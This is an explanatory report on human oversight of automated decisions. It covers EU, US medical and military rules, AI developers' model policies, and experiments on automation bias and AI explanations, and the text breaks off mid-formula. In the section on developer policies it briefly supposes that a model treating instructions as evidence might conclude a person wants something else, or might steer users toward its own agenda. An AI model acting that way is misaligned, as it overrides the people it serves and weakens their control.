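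A company can't avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules by adding a person to the process. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can count as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision. The Act does exempt some Annex III tools that pose no significant risk, including some that only prepare material for a human assessment, but the exemption depends on what the tool does.

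### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Human involvement can therefore affect whether the article applies. An organisation may still make a solely automated decision of this kind if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 gives these rights to the person affected by the decision, not to the system's operator.

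The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. Europe's data protection authorities rejected such token reviews in guidelines revised in 2018, saying that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA. Formally, the bank made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases.

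The court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain because it would not have made a decision.

The judgment makes the difference between formal and effective authority legally relevant. A bank employee's right to disregard the score did not determine who had made the decision. But the Court set no threshold for "draws strongly", and the rate at which banks follow scores is an imperfect measure of it. A loan officer who examines every file and agrees with an accurate score 95 times in 100 follows the score at the same rate as one who reads nothing and departs from it at random five times in 100.

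### Clinical software in the United States

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can help exempt software from medical device regulation. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act (2016). The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, it must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

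The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in guidance issued on 29 January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which replaced a version published three weeks earlier. Software that does not meet the conditions can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

Software for time-critical decisions is less likely to qualify for the exemption. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated such software as failing the third condition, partly because people are more prone to automation bias when they have little time. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the January revision moved this point to the fourth condition, reasoning that clinicians may not be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The National Law Review reports that the FDA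 will also consider how automated the software is.

The move changed the reasoning more than the result. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that software predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still a device. Covington notes that the FDA has not clarified which decisions are time-critical. The QT warning would probably qualify for the exemption, since a doctor can look up the interaction and order an ECG before she decides. She may not have time to do so on her fortieth warning of the shift, but the FDA's test depends on the software's intended use, not on a particular hospital's workload.

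The FDA's 2022 guidance also comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a plain-language explanation. It recommended that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the logic or methods behind the recommendations, the data used to develop them and the results of validation. It also recommended showing the clinician relevant gaps in the patient's data. A developer who wants to stay outside device regulation therefore has a commercial reason to disclose the basis of the software's advice, although the exemption doesn't depend on evidence that clinicians read the disclosure.

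### Human judgment over the use of force

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The weapons' hardware and software must be rigorously tested, and those who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. In 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

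"Appropriate levels" of human judgment has no agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Department of Defense for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 directive without clarifying it. Context does matter, since a ship's defence against incoming missiles leaves less time for thought than a planned strike. But an engineer can't test for "appropriate" judgment as she can for an invariant, because the phrase doesn't identify a state the weapon must never reach.

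Under the directive's more specific definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. *Just Security* tests the boundary between the two with a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to strike a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the operator selected those targets or only a formation that no longer exists.

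Some weapons can do more on their own than their users allow. The maker of the Altius drone has marketed it as capable of completing a mission while an operator supervises. In practice, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must approve each engagement. If only procedure imposes that limit, commanders can remove it with an order, whereas a limit built into the software would remain until someone changed the code.

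The directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that only ranks targets for a commander may fall outside it. *Just Security* says it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would treat AI agents that propose courses of action. Such tools could largely determine which targets a commander considers, and a rule about who authorises firing would do little to limit that influence.

### Rules that AI developers set for their models

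Companies that build general-purpose AI models also publish policies on how the models should treat the people who use them, but the terms in these policies can mislead. In Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, an "operator" is a business or individual that builds a product on the model, and a "user" is the person who converses with it. If a hospital offers its staff an assistant built on Claude, the hospital is the operator in Anthropic's sense, and the doctor who receives the advice is the user. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, has called the business the "developer". The AI Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain.

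OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness, which comes first, means that a model should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight, and should normally treat their instructions as the best evidence of what they value.

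Earlier versions of the Model Spec contained more specific rules. The 2025 rules barred models from steering users towards the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. They also required models working as agents to keep within an agreed scope, which included when to stop and ask for approval. These rules resemble non-coercion and operator authority. But if a model treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants, it might occasionally conclude that the person wants something else. A hospital that needs a doctor's refusal to be final should therefore enforce it in the software around the model.

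Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may try to change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. The constitution allows reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code but doesn't want to learn how to write it.

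Anthropic's constitution allows businesses that deploy Claude to restrict and customise its behaviour, but not to turn it against users. Claude should refuse to manipulate users against their interests by creating false urgency, making threats or exploiting their emotions, even if the business instructs it to. This gives staff some protection against an organisation that wants the assistant to pressure them, but none against a manager who reads the logs and reprimands everyone who rejected the assistant's advice.

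### Objections to human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, others stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". One of Green's two objections is that people can't do what the policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. This claim depends on experiments in which people received wrong advice.

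Green also objects that the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable. If critics show that a risk score is unreliable, an agency can answer that a caseworker always has the final say. The agency then has less reason to fix or abandon the score, and the caseworker may take the blame when it fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that evidence before the agency could adopt the tool.

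The second objection is weaker if people turn out to oversee a particular tool well. It still applies, because even a caseworker who catches half of a bad tool's errors misses the other half, and the agency might have done better without the tool.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also criticise policymakers who respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combined system has its own problems, such as poor handovers between person and machine. They recommend regulating the whole system and stating what the person is there to do, and they distinguish nine roles the person might have.

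| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | catch errors, adapt to unusual situations or counter bias |
| Resilience | take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | give reasons that make the decision more legitimate |
| Dignitary | protect the dignity of the people affected |
| Accountability | bear liability or blame |
| Stand-in | represent human values, or show that something has been done |
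| Friction | slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | preserve a human job |
| Interface | help people deal with the system |

An overseer who approves everything after a delay adds friction but corrects nothing, so the same behaviour can fulfil one law's purpose and defeat another's. The stated purpose of Article 14 of the AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks. This makes the overseer's role mainly corrective, so Green's first objection applies fully. Human intervention under the GDPR is partly meant to protect dignity. A loan applicant may value explaining her circumstances to a person who can change the outcome, even if that person is no more accurate than the score.

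The best reply to Green comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS accepts that just adding a person seldom prevents harm and sets out four conditions for effective oversight, adapted from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them and "fitting intentions", such as a commitment to fairness. The EDPS places much of the responsibility on organisations, which should give overseers enough time and make sure they don't fear consequences for overriding the system.

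The EDPS illustrates the need for agency with a profiling system that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019. The system sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A regulator who checked only the advisers' formal powers would have missed these obstacles.

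These conditions address obstacles that employers create, and an inspector can check several of them by looking at caseloads, training and staff policies. They do less about the limits of human attention. The EDPS itself quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that people have "an impossible task" when they must check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they can. The EDPS describes the four conditions as necessary, so an organisation could meet all of them and still have overseers who miss most errors. Even then, Green's demand for evidence about each tool would still be reasonable.

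When the AI Act's oversight rules take effect in December 2027, regulators will be able to check whether a recruitment system has a working override and whether its users have been trained. The legal text establishes only the duty, so to learn whether it improves decisions, researchers will have to give people advice that is sometimes wrong and see how often they reject it.

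## Laboratory experiments with wrong advice

In the standard experiment, researchers give people a task and advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often they follow the wrong advice. Participants face little or no consequences for refusing, so the results show how independently people decide when they are free to refuse.

People also make mistakes without advice, so the number of mistakes they make after wrong advice means little until researchers compare it with something else. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on the comparison they choose.

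| Wrong advice compared with ... | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| no advice | whether people would have done better alone |
| only correct advice | the harm of wrong advice plus the lost benefit of correct advice |
| the same wrong advice from a person | whether a machine's errors are harder to reject than a person's |
| each participant's own earlier answer | how often advice overturns a correct judgment |

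### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), though some later accounts call them flight crews.

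Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

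| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid silent (6): missed | 41% | 3% |
| Aid wrong (6): instruction followed | 65% | not applicable |
| Aid right (88): correct response | 94% | 82% |
| All 100: correct response | 89% | 84% |

The aid improved the students' overall performance but made them far more likely to miss an event when it failed. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on how much harm a missed event does, and in a cockpit one missed event may outweigh many small gains.

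The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although a correlation can't show which came first. The students also didn't put the attention they saved into the joystick task, where the two groups performed about equally well.

Pilots make these errors too. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly scenarios where they could make both omission and commission errors. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, without significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing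 cues that had not been there. An operator's sincere account of why she accepted a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Kate Goddard and colleagues published a review in 2012 that focused on healthcare. They favoured measuring the bias by how often wrong advice made people abandon a correct answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues report in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that the Goddard review found rates of 6% to 11% across medical fields.

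### Physicians and a language model

Qazi and colleagues tested doctors' use of a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

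Three doctors scored the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger, at about 28 points per case if both groups did equally well on the other three.

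It is less clear how much of the gap is harm, because the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists only these two groups and no group without advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 80%, correct advice added about five points and flawed advice took away about seven. If they would have scored 73%, flawed advice did no net harm and the gap came from correct advice helping the other group.

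Other studies suggest that some of the 14-point difference among Qazi's physicians was harm from the wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those with conventional resources only, and the difference was not statistically significant. If correct advice helped Qazi's physicians as little, most of the 14 points would be harm, but the two trials used different doctors and cases.

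Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make a different criticism, arguing that the trial may not have measured anything specific to automation because wrong information from any source makes doctors' answers worse. A textbook with planted errors or a mistaken colleague might have misled the doctors as much.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give other physicians the same recommendations, right and wrong, and attribute them to a human consultant. If A and H are average scores with advice from the AI and the human, the effect specific to AI is

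(A<sub>right</sub> − A<sub>wrong</sub>) − (H<sub>right</sub> − H<sub>wrong</sub>).

If the consultant's errors also lower scores by 14 points, the difference is zero and the critics are right. If they lower scores by 9 points, the remaining 5 come from the belief that a machine gave the advice. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of each loss was harm from the wrong advice. The experiment would still test only the label, because all the physicians would read the same wording. To test whether a language model's fluent prose makes its errors persuasive, researchers would also have to compare its advice with advice that consultants wrote themselves.

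The criticism changes what the result should be called more than what it implies for oversight. A doctor who accepts wrong advice has failed to catch the error, whether a person or a machine made it. But if the critics are right, warnings specifically about automation would not address the problem, and a second opinion from a person could mislead her just as easily.

### The same advice from a person and from a machine

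*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports part of this comparison, made with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

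When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After adjustment, the AI label increased the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average gap was about 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, and the difference was not significant.

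These results support most of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument. Teachers were off by 1.4 points when they saw a harsh mark labelled as a colleague's, and changing the label to AI increased the error by only about a fifth, or 0.3 points. Some of the 1.4 points may not come from the advice, since no teachers graded the exercise without a suggested mark. The extra 0.3 points, however, can't be an ordinary effect of wrong information, because the suggested mark was the same under both labels.

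The reason the label mattered is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a belief that the AI was competent. Yet teachers on average rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions. They also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they had just given.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also varied the source of the advice. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

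The cadets and the public both changed their answers slightly more often after advice from the AI, but neither difference was statistically significant. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The description of the testing made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' caution would make sense in the field, but it could not help them in the experiment because the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random.

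### Time pressure and first judgments

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with estimates from an AI model, and the researchers compared their answers with their earlier ones. The model was accurate on about half the images, and its errors on the rest were its own, not planted by the researchers. In each round, the experts assessed half the images under a ten-second countdown.

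The AI made the experts more accurate on average. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. Correct advice led an expert to abandon a wrong answer in 29 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, and wrong advice led an expert to abandon a right one in 38, or about 7%.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. The 560 assessments include many in which wrong advice could not overturn a correct judgment, because the model was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the model was wrong. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and estimates of tumour cells vary widely, so some experts might have changed their answers anyway.

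Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to be confident about the difference.

The evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is better, because it draws on nearly all the assessments. If I is an expert's first estimate, A the AI's and F her final one, her reliance on the AI is

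|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after the AI suggests 40% has a reliance score of 0.5, and one who adopts the AI's figure scores 1. Average reliance rose slightly, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Real deadlines in pathology come from a queue of specimens rather than a timer on each one. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, with some finding that people rely less on automation when time is short.

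### Expertise and training

Experience in the task gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more advanced training greatly reduced automation bias, but the estimate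 is based on only 20 residents.

Knowing about AI seems to help less than knowing the task. Qazi's physicians had all completed a course on AI and still followed bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had its clearest effect on those who were confident with technology or held a postgraduate degree. The differences between subgroups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that enthusiasts make better overseers.

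The West Point experiment seems at first to contradict this. On the easier images, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Participants' knowledge and experience of AI didn't predict their errors once the researchers accounted for group membership.

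The groups differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. The public's score was about what they would get by guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

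To test training fairly, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick assigned it at random in a follow-up to their flight experiment. They told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. According to Skitka's NASA report, students told only that they could verify followed 64% of the wrong instructions, and those taught about the errors followed 43%. Requiring students to verify made no significant difference, and neither did adding a second crew member.

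The training did not reduce omission errors. That makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when an aid gives no alert, they have to keep watching everything without a cue. One short lesson did cut commission errors by about a third, so Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias is right only if "prevent" means "eliminate". The participants were students in a single session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last or carry over to professionals.

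### The effort of refusing

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when rejecting an AI's answer takes more work than accepting it. In the experiment, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Some only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

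Workers who had to enter the right figure when they rejected the AI's figure rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy therefore did not fall, and in the simplest comparison it was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra work may have discouraged people who only vaguely suspected an error from rejecting the figure. Whether a hospital would gain from requiring corrections depends, as with overrides in general, on whether accepting a wrong figure does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

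Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because the workers were already trying. Workers with a more favourable view of AI let more errors through, but fewer than half of the workers, those who had completed an earlier survey, gave their views. Everyone saw suggestions from the supposed AI, so Beck and colleagues can't say how the workers would have done without the suggestions.

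### Rejecting good advice

Experiments also show the opposite error, underuse of good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall. Beck and colleagues' own experiment did not reproduce this pattern. Workers who received three wrong suggestions at the start treated later suggestions the same way as workers who received three correct ones. The workers may not have noticed the early errors, since nobody told them which suggestions were wrong.

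In Goh and colleagues' trial, a language model working alone scored 16 points higher on diagnosis than physicians using conventional resources, but physicians with access to the model scored only two points higher. They must have ignored much of the model's advice or failed to ask for it.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, but these figures probably exaggerate aversion to AI advice. The researchers count a rejection whenever someone received correct advice and did not change their answer. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as 236 cadets would produce in five easy rounds if 44% of the rounds came with AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

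### Planted errors and artificial tasks

Researchers who plant errors know exactly which advice is wrong, but the share of errors people catch depends on which ones the researchers choose. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 31% of those they could spot only if they understood the rules for reporting emissions. An experimenter could make the same people look vigilant or careless by changing the mix of errors. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working model, though its mistakes may not resemble those of another system.

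Participants in these experiments also see wrong advice far more often than they would with a good system. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues in 12 of 40. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a system that errs once in 1,000 cases may therefore be less likely to catch each error than these participants were. They would also encounter far fewer errors, so the rate at which participants miss errors in a laboratory can't predict the total harm.

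Most of the recent experiments also measure only commission errors, because participants receive a recommendation on every case and never have to notice that the system has failed to give one. The students in the 1999 experiment missed 41% of the events the system failed to flag, but they were pressing buttons in response to simple gauges, so that figure may not apply to a hospital ward.

In a laboratory experiment, no patient is harmed if a participant is wrong, and no manager asks her why she disagreed with the software. Real stakes might make people check the advice more carefully, while a heavy workload or fear of blame might make them defer to it more. A single session is also too short for participants to learn a tool's weaknesses or lose their own skills through disuse.

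Perhaps most importantly, laboratory tasks tend to give the person and the machine the same information. A participant looking at a tissue image or an aircraft's wings has no private information like the follow-up ECG in the QT case, so she can outperform the system only by interpreting the same evidence better. These experiments test whether people can spot a machine's mistakes, but they leave out the situation in which an operator has the best reason to refuse its advice, which is when she knows something the machine doesn't.

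## Experiments on explanations

An operator can best use knowledge the machine lacks if she can tell what the machine left out. A plain-language explanation is supposed to help by giving her grounds she can check. But it may only make her more confident in the advice, whether or not the advice is right, and it may not match the real reason for the system's output. To tell whether an explanation helps people check advice or only raises their confidence in it, experimenters have to look at right and wrong advice separately. People who are checking should accept less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, while people who are only more confident will accept more of both.

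### Explanations that raise agreement

Researchers could not make this distinction in many early trials, because the AI was far better at the task than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

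Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

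Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions but raised it on the book reviews, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues also added an argument for the AI's second-choice answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The reviews had only two possible answers, so people must have rejected right answers there as well as wrong ones.

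Explanations did little to improve clinicians' accuracy either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians in 13 US states used case notes and chest X-rays to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in hospital patients. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Predictions from a deliberately biased model cut the clinicians' accuracy from a baseline of 73% to 61.7%. With image-based explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised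 it to 88.5%, which was also not a significant gain.

Jabbour's clinicians had to work out from the images that the model was biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, told people about possible bias directly. They asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. They assigned the same criminal histories to men and women of different races, so the records could not justify treating the groups differently. Participants decided alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they decided alone, but were only marginally fairer than with recommendations and no chart.

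Daish and colleagues produced the bias figures in the charts with a random number generator, not from a real model, so the charts couldn't help anyone identify a particular bad recommendation. At most they reminded people to think about fairness, which may be useful to a parole board but doesn't give it grounds for refusing a particular piece of advice.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice largely because checking it costs too much effort. Suppose an operator thinks the advice has a probability p of being wrong, and accepting wrong advice would cost her L. If checking always reveals the right answer, it is worth pL to her on average, so she should check only when

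pL > c,

where c is the cost of checking. An explanation can make her more likely to check by lowering c. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, it changes little.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested explanations with mazes that had four possible exits. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a route crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size.

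Other participants received the same route in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted about as many wrong answers as people who received no explanation. The words were easy to understand, but checking them meant tracing each step on the maze. An explanation in plain language can therefore still be too laborious to check.

Higher stakes also led people to accept fewer wrong answers from the AI when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Someone who expected the AI to be wrong one time in five would gain an average of 10 cents per maze by checking its answer at the higher rate, but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

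In an exploratory test, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This suggests that people will reject advice they can see is wrong, but few real systems could offer such a signal. Software that could reliably detect the illegal step could usually be made to correct the answer instead.

### Laypeople and physicians with a dermatology tool

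Language models can produce a readable explanation for almost any conclusion. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with three other ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

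In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph with and without the AI, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's answers without the AI.

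| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions, which is consistent with it mainly raising confidence. After adjustment, a wrong prediction did 4.8 points more harm with the written explanation than when shown alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). Among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor, people trusted the written ones more than the heat maps or sets of similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

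Even so, the written explanation gave the best average accuracy, because the AI was usually right. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the table implies that adding the written explanation to a prediction changes accuracy by

4.8a − 6.5(1 − a)

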